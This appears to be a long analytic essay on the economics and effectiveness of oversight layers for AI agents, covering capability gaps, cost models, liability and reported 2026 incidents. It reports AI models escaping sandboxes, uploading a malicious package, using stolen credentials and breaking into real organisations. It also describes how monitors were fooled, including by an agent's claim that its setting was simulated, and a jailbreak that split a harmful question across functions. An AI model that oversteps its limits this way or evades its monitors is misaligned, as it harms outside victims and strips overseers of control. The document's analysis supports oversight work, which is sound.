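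Guan and colleagues warned that monitoring an agent's reasoning might work less well if developers changed their training methods or data, or simply kept scaling up their models. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI has since acknowledged that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes this passage and argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if this kind of monitoring stops working.

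Oversight also depends on how well models can control what they write. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, which it considered good news for monitoring. In its December tests, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests measured what models can do on request, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

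AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45 percent excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64 percent of its total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by a code name, scored 32 percent on the same measure.

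However, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is useful to a developer that can't afford a better overseer, because a stronger sandbox leaves an agent with only the complicated escape routes. Even a monitor that can't see the agent's reasoning tends to notice those. Tightening an agent's permissions can therefore make up for part of a capability gap, and it usually costs less than training a larger model. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

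A predictive overseer would depend somewhat less on visible reasoning, since its main task is to forecast what an action will do. When an agent's reasoning is available, Scientist AI would treat it as a claim rather than a fact, which might let the overseer use it without being misled. As agents wrote out less of their reasoning, the overseer would have to do more of the forecasting itself, which would again require a more capable model.

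### How far behind an independent overseer would start

A developer can use its newest model as an overseer and have no capability gap. An outside organisation such as LawZero, which cannot afford to train a full-scale model, would probably have to build on an open-weight one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved, and calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A government that did not want its overseer built on a Chinese model such as Kimi might have to accept a lag closer to Ergo's.

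The lag is longer in some specialist fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Cybersecurity is also one of the fields where an overseer most needs to understand what the agent is doing.

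Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about 4.4 months. It also estimates that the length of task closed models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. By the same formula, Raschka's 93 days correspond to tasks only about 1.5 times as long.

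The gap would widen before the overseer reached any customers. If fine-tuning and testing took six months, the agent would by then be about nine months ahead and able to complete tasks three times as long as the overseer could. After another six months in service without an upgrade, the tasks would be nearly seven times as long. An independent overseer would therefore need regular replacement, as the earlier cost estimates assumed. Most of its disadvantage would come from the time its builders took, rather than from the model they started with.

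Two other things could make the starting gap larger than 93 days. Raschka compared finished models, while LawZero would prefer to start from one that has not gone through reinforcement learning, which is usually less capable. He also compared released models, and a developer's internal agents may be ahead of those. A developer could avoid most of the lag by renting a rival's newest model as its overseer, but it would have to show the rival its customers' data, and Goel's results suggest the two models would share many errors.

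### Which harms a weaker overseer would miss

Nobody has measured how detection falls as the capability gap grows for each kind of harm. The table below uses the Elo formula to show how much the answer could vary. Each row uses two inputs, both of them guesses. The first is the overseer's head start, which is its advantage in rating points when it is as capable as the agent. The second is the number of rating points the overseer loses for every 100 points of capability gap.

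| Harm | Head start | Points lost per 100 of gap | Detected with no gap | Detected at a 100-point gap | Detected at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain destructive commands | 700 | 20 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Specialist misuse | 400 | 50 | 91% | 88% | 76% |
| Subtle sabotage | 200 | 100 | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Slow, long-term effects | −200 | 50 | 24% | 19% | 9% |

The capability gap between the overseer and the agent barely affects detection of plainly destructive commands, because recognising them takes so little capability. Specialist misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon, requires an overseer with expert knowledge, but a developer can train the overseer on a narrow subject. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, protect models much larger than themselves. I expect detection to fall more steeply as the gap widens where the agent can invent methods that the training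 examples never covered.

Capability matters most in the subtle sabotage row, because the agent chooses actions that look like ordinary work. The assumed loss of 100 points may be too pessimistic, because the more capable Houdinis in Backdoor Code did not hide flaws better. It may also be too optimistic for large codebases. If a three-month lag is worth roughly 100 points, an independent overseer with that lag would catch about 64 percent of sabotage, compared with 76 percent for an equally capable one. The difference matters, but it is smaller than the loss from using a copy of the agent that shares its aims and approves everything.

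Even an overseer as capable as the agent does badly when the effects of the agent's actions are slow to appear. An agent that cuts a factory's maintenance schedule by a few percent each month may never propose an action that looks dangerous, and there is no conclusive evidence of harm until a machine fails. Having an engineer review the whole schedule twice a year would help more than paying for a more capable overseer.

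## Why a competing developer would or would not install one

A developer deciding whether to install an oversight layer will compare what the layer costs with what it saves or earns. If the developer cares only about profit, it will count only its own share of the harm the layer prevents.

### One developer's decision

Such a developer should install a layer if:

s × H + R > C + D + F + E

H is the harm the layer prevents in a year, and s is the share of it that the developer would have borne through compensation, fines or lost customers. R is the extra revenue from customers who trust the agent more or let it work with less supervision. The costs are C for computation, D for delay, F for business lost to false alarms, and E for the attention of engineers and managers.

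Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on computation for its coding agent. An oversight layer would prevent $100 million of harm, but the developer would have borne only 5 percent of that, or $5 million. The layer would also bring in $30 million of extra revenue, so the developer's total benefit would be $35 million. A compute overhead of 25 percent would cost $100 million, delay $10 million, false alarms $15 million and attention $10 million, for a total of $135 million. The developer would therefore refuse to install the layer. The table shows the results for other overheads and other shares of the harm.

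| Compute overhead | Developer's share of harm | Benefits | Costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | $35m | $135m | −$100m |
| 25% | 50% | $80m | $135m | −$55m |
| 1% | 5% | $35m | $39m | −$4m |
| 1% | 50% | $80m | $39m | +$41m |

In this example, cutting the overhead improves the result by $96 million, while raising the developer's share of the harm improves it by $45 million. Neither change alone is enough to get the developer to install the layer. At 25 percent overhead, the developer would refuse it even if it had to pay for all the harm, but at 1 percent it would install one once it had to pay for more than 9 percent of the harm.

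The cut in overhead saves 24 percent of the computing bill, and the rise in liability adds 45 percent of the harm prevented, so liability has the larger effect when the harm prevented exceeds about 53 percent of the computing bill, or $213 million here. Overseeing an agent that occasionally deletes files probably prevents less harm than that, but overseeing one that runs a bank's payments could prevent much more.

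The overhead of Anthropic's chatbot classifiers has fallen from roughly 50 percent to 1 percent, but a predictive overseer might not achieve the same reduction. At 50 percent overhead, a developer that bore half the harm would install the layer only if it prevented more than $410 million of harm a year. At 1 percent, computation makes up only $4 million of the $39 million cost, and halving the false alarms would save more than eliminating the computing cost.

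A second overseer is harder to justify, because H then includes only the harm that the existing layer misses. Suppose unguarded agents would cause $200 million of harm a year and the existing layer stops 83 percent of it, in line with auto mode's 17 percent miss rate. An outside overseer that caught half of the rest would prevent $17 million of harm. A developer with a 5 percent share would save $850,000, which would pay for very few engineers. LawZero will face this problem if it offers Scientist AI to a company that already has a layer.

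### Two developers

Competition makes installing an oversight layer less attractive, because customers can move to a rival whose agent is faster or cheaper. Rivals also share the benefit of the layer, since a serious accident at one company can reduce trust in all of them.

Suppose an oversight layer costs each of two developers $30 million a year in computation, delay and attention, and saves each $5 million in liability. A developer without a layer has accidents that cost both developers $20 million in lost public trust. If only one developer installs a layer, it also loses $10 million of business to the other. The table shows each developer's annual gain, in millions of dollars, compared with a market in which neither has a layer.

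| | B installs | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A installs | A +15, B +15 | A −15, B +30 |
| A skips | A +30, B −15 | A 0, B 0 |

Developer A earns $15 million more by skipping the oversight layer, whatever developer B does. B is in the same position, so both skip it, although each would be $15 million better off if both installed one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Let c be the cost of the layer, l the liability it saves, w the loss of trust it prevents at each company, and m the business that a lone installer loses. Each developer's best choice is to install if:

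l + w > c + m

Each developer prefers both installing a layer to neither installing one if l + 2w > c. The dilemma therefore exists only when c is between l + w − m and l + 2w, or between $15 million and $45 million in the example. If the cost fell from $30 million to $10 million, each developer would install a layer without any agreement. Each would also do so if the liability saving rose from $5 million to $25 million. Developers would welcome lower costs but probably resist heavier liability, which would also make them pay more for accidents that the layer failed to prevent.

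Above $45 million, the companies have no dilemma, because both prefer to skip the layer. An agreement between them would not help, even if the public would benefit greatly from two layers.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio also described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. He said a company that put safety first would not release a dangerous model and would then drop out of the race. But holding back a model costs far more than adding a cheap oversight layer, so companies should find it easier to agree on layers than on slowing down. Rivals can also copy a layer quickly, and if they do, the first company to install one loses customers only briefly.

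Most of the available evidence about competitive pressure concerns the harder problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the document Anthropic published before its planned sale of shares that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it does not automate its own research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a warning in the same filing that additional safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position.

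### Attention and LawZero's plan

Bengio thinks companies lack attention more than money. He said in the interview that competition makes it hard for them to consider even "a slightly different way of doing things", and that they concentrate on small improvements to their current methods. Anthropic's finances are consistent with this. Mowshowitz says the company has $131 billion on hand, so a $2 billion training run would use about 1.5 percent of it.

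LawZero plans to begin with an add-on, a guardrail for companies' existing agents. Bengio expects companies to adopt this much more readily than a new way of training, which would require them to commit people and rewrite code. Adding the predictor to companies' current monitors would also give LawZero time to develop an agent based on the same principles.

Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might bet on the new training method to leap ahead. A leading company would be less willing to move 20 percent of its staff to a project that might fail. Bengio found this plausible but named no candidate, and said he would prefer that a coalition of governments fund the most advanced systems.

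Companies can make security a priority when they feel threatened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing work on most new features. Most of this happened in the spring, before the company discovered that its models had broken into outside systems. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the transfer lasted three months, the pay alone came to about $19 million. Anthropic spent this effort on familiar defences, such as tighter access to its systems, which supports Bengio's view that it would be hard to persuade developers to adopt an unfamiliar training method. At the same pay, ten engineers working for six months to install an outside guardrail would cost $2.5 million.

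The first buyers may be developers' customers rather than developers. Be Giant describes Scientist AI as a way to give control to the people who use and deploy models such as Claude and Gemini. These customers often bear more of the harm than the developer, as PocketOS did when it lost its database. However, a customer can check only the actions that pass through its own systems, and it has less money than a developer to spend on checking them.

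A serious objection to the plan is that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. In a summary of the interview, Wiblin reports that critics make this argument because the most advanced models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. If LawZero's planned 2027 demonstration convinced a company in the middle of that year, and the company took 18 months to train and install a full-scale version, the overseer would start work at the end of 2028. By then, the length of task that agents can complete would have grown almost tenfold since the demonstration if it doubled every 5.5 months.

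Bengio's answer to this objection is to release an imperfect version of Scientist AI early and strengthen its guarantees if there is time. Goldman (2026) quotes him in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* as increasingly confident of success in "a reasonable number of years", which is too vague to settle the matter. An early version could keep recognising plainly destructive commands for years, but existing layers already do that. The objection is strongest for subtle sabotage, where an overseer needs the most capability and Scientist AI's honesty would add the most.

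### What customers would pay for

A layer that replaces human approval can pay for itself even if it prevents no harm to the developer. Suppose a customer's 1,000 engineers each approve 40 commands a day and spend ten seconds on each command. At $100 an hour and 220 working days a year, those approvals cost about $2.4 million a year. OpenAI's Auto-review eliminates nearly all such interruptions, and a seller could charge for part of the saving. Customers who already run their agents without approvals would save nothing.

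A layer can also let a developer launch a model earlier, as the strict biology classifier did for Fable 5. If a model earns $50 million a month in profit, launching it one month earlier is worth more than the $39 million annual cost of the cheap layer in the example.

Developers have a harder time selling trust, because a customer notices every false alarm but may never learn of a miss, and cannot easily compare two products' miss rates. Competition may therefore reward developers more for setting a loose threshold, which raises fewer alarms, than for building an accurate overseer. If an independent tester measured miss rates, careful developers could advertise their results.

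Some developers also have more trust to lose. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes describes agent failures as an operational risk that grows as agents receive more autonomy. These failures could create legal liability, slow deployment and damage business customers' trust. Rolfes also notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, so the company might lose more customers than a rival that had promised less would after the same accident.

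### Insurance and product liability

An insurer could charge a lower premium to a developer that installs a layer. If the layer cut the developer's expected insured losses from $20 million to $10 million a year, the premium could fall by up to about $10 million. The insurer would need evidence of the layer's miss rate to offer that discount. Without the discount, insurance would weaken the case for a layer, because the insurer would pay for harm that the developer might otherwise have tried to prevent.

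Insurance works best for frequent, limited losses such as deleted databases. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a catastrophe causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1 percent of the loss. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise.

The developer's own wealth also limits what it could pay. If an accident caused $2 trillion of damage, all of Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than 7 percent of it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no court could make a developer pay for most of a harm on that scale.

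Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Such a filing is meant to inform investors, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic is indifferent to the public. But investors, too, have a financial reason to care mainly about the part of the harm that affects the company.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will increase that part for some products. It covers software, including AI systems, and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the maker was careless. In technically complex cases, a court may presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

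The directive would do little for a business like PocketOS, because only individuals can claim compensation under it and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. Someone whose personal assistant deleted the family photographs might have a claim, but a company whose coding agent deleted orders_tmp would have to rely on its contract or other law. The directive therefore gives developers of consumer agents a stronger reason to install a layer than developers of business agents. That reason could become stronger as layers become common, because the legal test for a defect depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect.

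### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

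Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used a security company's stolen credentials to go further. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real. A wider search later found a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Opus 4.6, in January.

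Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched its records, they would have borne the harm without knowing who had caused it. The share of harm that a developer pays for therefore depends on how often somebody traces an incident back to it. If people trace one incident in five and the developer then pays for half the damage, its share is 10 percent. If outsiders kept better records, that share would rise even if the law stayed the same.

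The discovery of the intrusions disrupted Anthropic's work. The company stopped all its hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also scanned about 481 million transcripts and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator. A layer that prevented the intrusions would have protected the victims and spared Anthropic most of this disruption and extra work.

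In September, Anthropic tested whether its existing overseers would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The table shows the results.

| Overseer | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that screen for hacking requests | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| After-the-fact monitor | Missed, about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm | Caught, about 50% of actions flagged |

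The after-the-fact monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated as true the agent's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Auto mode, which never receives the agent's explanations, did much better on this case but did badly on the research model, possibly because its instructions were to allow legitimate hacking exercises.

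These results show that an overseer can recognise this kind of attack, but they probably overstate its value. Anthropic had left the classifiers and auto mode out of the tests because they flag so much legitimate hacking work. The classifiers reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the models had attacked anyone, so they would have stopped the harmless tests as well. For this use, the company needed an overseer that could distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

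Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic designed it after learning about them, so it could perform worse on a new kind of escape.

Anthropic also believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents. An overseer's benefit should therefore include only the harm it prevents when such cheaper precautions fail. Suppose an intrusion costs a developer $50 million and an overseer would stop two out of three. The overseer would save an average of about $670,000 a year if isolation fails once in 50 years, or $6.7 million a year if it fails once in five.

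Better training reduces the value of a layer too. In a simulation of these tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages do not predict ordinary use. None of this evidence concerns a predictive overseer. Such an overseer might have weighed more carefully the signs that the targets were real, or it might have made the same mistake.

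### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The incidents also drew the attention of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands for documents run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.

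Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An inquiry like this makes an incident more expensive even if no victim sues. It also affects more than one company, like the shared loss of trust in the two-developer example.

Whether the FTC inquiry makes an oversight layer more attractive depends on what the agency objects to. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If it objected that a company had left users exposed to harm, a better overseer would help. If it objected that a company had exaggerated its safeguards, the cheapest remedy would be to promise less. Anthropic also expects the government to single it out for scrutiny, and an overseer would not reduce whatever part of that scrutiny is political. The inquiry is evidence that incidents cost developers money, but it does not yet show how much of that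 money a layer would save.

### An in-house overseer or an outside one

A developer that decides to install a layer must also decide whether to build the overseer itself. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| | In-house overseer | Outside overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's activations | Full access, so cheap probes are possible | No access unless the developer grants it |
| Confidentiality | Customers' data stays with the developer | Another organisation may see the data |
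| Delay | Short | Longer if each check crosses the internet |
| Independence | Weak, since the seller controls the threshold | Stronger, but dependent on who pays |
| Shared failure | Likely to share the agent's mistakes | One flaw can affect every developer that uses it |

An in-house overseer is cheaper, faster and better for confidentiality, and a developer notices these advantages every day. The benefits of an independent overseer appear mainly when something goes wrong, so without pressure from customers, insurers or regulators, most developers would probably build their own.

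An outside supplier could reduce the disadvantages by letting the developer run the overseer on the developer's own servers. Customers' data would then stay on those servers, and the checks would be faster. But the developer would control the threshold and could collect the overseer's verdicts, and training on them might teach a future agent to evade the overseer. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it added a blocking classifier to its training environments, and it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it. A contract for an outside overseer would need to forbid training on its verdicts and let the supplier check the threshold.

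Independence matters because a developer's own staff are under pressure to keep work moving. Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. Anthropic reports that in some cases its reviewers dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An outside reviewer could make the same mistake but would have less reason to hurry.

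Outside organisations face pressures too. Soltys reports that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure, yet most of its announced funding now comes from two governments. An overseer paid by the developers it checked would have an even clearer reason to keep them happy.

Sharing an outside overseer also makes developers more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of five developers has its own overseer, and each overseer has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a new kind of attack. At least one will miss it 41 percent of the time, but all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If the five developers share one overseer with the same 10 percent chance, it will miss the attack at all five 10 percent of the time. The average number of failures is the same, but simultaneous failures are harder to contain and insure.

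A developer can get some of the benefits of both kinds of overseer by using an in-house one for inline checks and an outside one to review a sample of actions afterwards. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, and each day the in-house overseer misses 100 harmful ones of the same kind. An outside overseer that reviewed a random 2 percent of the actions would review about two of those 100, and if it recognised half of the harmful actions it reviewed, it would find about one a day. The developer would usually learn within a day or two that its in-house overseer was missing this kind of action, for 2 percent of the cost of a full review, but by then a hundred or more harmful actions would have gone through.

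## What has been installed so far

The leading AI developers already run many oversight layers, most of which they built themselves. The most widely used layers do one narrow job at low cost. They also benefit the business directly, either by saving customers time or by letting a developer release a model that it would otherwise withhold under its own safety policy. The main exception is OpenAI's monitoring of its own research models, which is broad, expensive and invisible to customers.

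### Misuse classifiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use classifiers with their public models to catch dangerous requests and, if necessary, stop a reply. They usually do this because of their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets similar thresholds for several kinds of ability.

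In January 2026 Anthropic reported that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak (one method that works for many different requests) for its latest weapons classifiers. These classifiers have an overhead of about 1 percent and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. Attackers could get past the previous version by scattering a harmful question through a program as innocent-looking functions and asking the model to reassemble it.

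An attacker who gets past a classifier may still get poor answers. Some jailbreaks lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent. Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less. Google DeepMind, which developed similar classifiers for requests about cyberattacks, found that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time with every method it tried.

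None of these classifiers would have helped PocketOS, because a request to tidy up a database has nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review check actions before they take effect and can block them. People adopt these features because they replace frequent permission requests, which people had mostly stopped reading.

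According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. By June 2026, 48 percent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let almost any command run without approval. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority had approved every command beginning with "python", and that one configuration file let Codex launch a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

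Anthropic also tested how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more requests. They blocked only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89 to 89.6 percent.

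The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs. Engineers would probably be more careful with their own company's database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

The main attraction for customers is that the agent can keep working. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused seven of the 720 requests it examined. The agent found a safer method in four cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user faced three interruptions instead of 720. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Some of that difference may be because the most active teams adopted auto mode first.

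By April 2026, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the computing that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. The layer remains optional for customers. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer has nothing to review if a user has set Codex never to ask for approval.

### How much the approval checks miss

Published miss rates for the two products range from under 1 percent to 81 percent, depending on the test.

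| Layer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the study of human testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | Attacks written by Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% |
| Auto mode | Stress test with 142 harmful actions | 81% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
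| Auto-review | Artificial cases of planted instructions | 0.7% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic gave the overseer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Auto mode also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, catching about half of those it had previously missed.

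The 17 percent figure comes from the most realistic cases, but there were only 52 of these, with nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

The worst result comes from a stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Its 128 scenarios varied in factors such as how much damage an action could do and how many objects it affected. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 harmful actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the overseer, because auto mode exempts actions such as edits inside the project folder. The overseer missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it examined, or 70 percent.

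These scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so the results do not predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. They do show that a company whose engineers often give vague instructions about shared systems should not rely on the 17 percent figure. The command to delete orders_tmp illustrates this risk because the user asked for a deletion and the overseer has to decide how much the request covered.

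### Monitoring agents inside the laboratories

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would expand the monitoring of its models during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed the decision to the intrusion at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

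This monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used in development. OpenAI is absorbing the expense, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company will not charge customers for it directly. The overhead is far higher than that of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, probably because the monitors follow everything the research models do, while the classifiers look for only a few kinds of prohibited help.

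Avoiding delays alone would not justify that overhead. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Eleven days is about 3 percent of a year, so oversight would have to prevent six or seven such pauses a year to offset a 20 percent overhead. OpenAI presumably also considered lawsuits, lost trust and the risk of a much worse escape.

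OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring cascade: probes on the model's activations, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an agent that investigates further, an automated investigation, and a response by staff.

For research models, much of this oversight works after an action has started. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the models train without live internet access, and that if one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to halt a job. A coding agent working at 840 actions an hour could take about eight more actions in that time. The system also stops the models if the control software itself fails, so that an overloaded layer does not let everything through.

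OpenAI's employees use Codex with an inline check called Auto-review turned on. The agent must stay in a sandbox and ask before contacting unfamiliar internet addresses. For one internal model that works for long periods, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause it so the user can decide whether the alarm was justified. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Since OpenAI had studied the model's failures while developing the safeguards, new kinds of misbehaviour could be harder to catch.

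A monitor can only catch actions it receives. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that in mid-2026 OpenAI's monitoring could cover 99.2 percent of internal Codex traffic but only about 75 to 94 percent of other agent traffic from its stronger models. A monitor that received 75 percent of the traffic and recognised 90 percent of the harmful actions in it would catch about 68 percent of harmful actions overall. OpenAI said in November that it now monitors all internal uses involving tools.

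At Anthropic, auto mode is the default for employees who use Claude Code. It stopped one agent from shutting down processes and deleting jobs, which would have interrupted training on hundreds of GPUs, and another from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. Anthropic would have borne nearly all the harm in both cases, so it had a much stronger reason to install a check than it would for accidents that harm strangers. Anthropic also runs monitors that examine agents' work afterwards. METR (2026) tested the company's internal monitoring and security for three weeks and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

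There is less evidence about the agents Google uses internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. By taking part, Google showed that it was willing to let outsiders examine the risk, but an occasional review does not check each action as an oversight layer would.

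Meta uses an automated system, RADAR, to review code changes that its agents help write before the changes enter the company's codebase. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year while the time available for human review stayed flat. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and approved about 62 percent of them. The approved changes caused problems in live systems one-fiftieth as often as changes that people reviewed, but RADAR sorts changes by risk, so people probably reviewed the riskier ones.

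### Guardrails for companies that deploy agents

A company that deploys agents can use the check supplied with the agent, build one as Uber did, or buy one separately. Amazon and Microsoft sell guardrails through their cloud services, and security companies have been buying start-ups that make them. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Guardrails typically scan for planted instructions, leaked data and prohibited content, and customers can set them to block what they find.

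Customers often choose a guardrail to make agents less annoying to use. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were slowing the team down. Auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of the team's sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful.

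The figure is weak evidence on its own. If a typical session had about 26 actions and errors were independent, auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would produce a block in 10 percent of sessions even if no action were harmful. Gusto would need to know how many of the blocks were justified.

A test of planted instructions shows why buyers should also ask how an agent performs without its guardrail. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. Attacks on Codex succeeded 5.83 percent of the time with Auto-review on and 19.03 percent of the time with full access and no review, so Auto-review stopped about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

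No attack succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with permission checks off. The models themselves provided nearly all the protection in this test, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. The comparison with Codex also calls for some caution, because a competitor of OpenAI paid for it and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

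### Tests with the safeguards off

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a September 2026 briefing that AI companies sometimes run new models internally before putting safeguards in place. He said this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not name a case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The claim comes from the briefing, not from the paper that Chan and his colleague Sam Manning had just published with co-authors including Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. That paper concerns the future risk of AI speeding up its own development.

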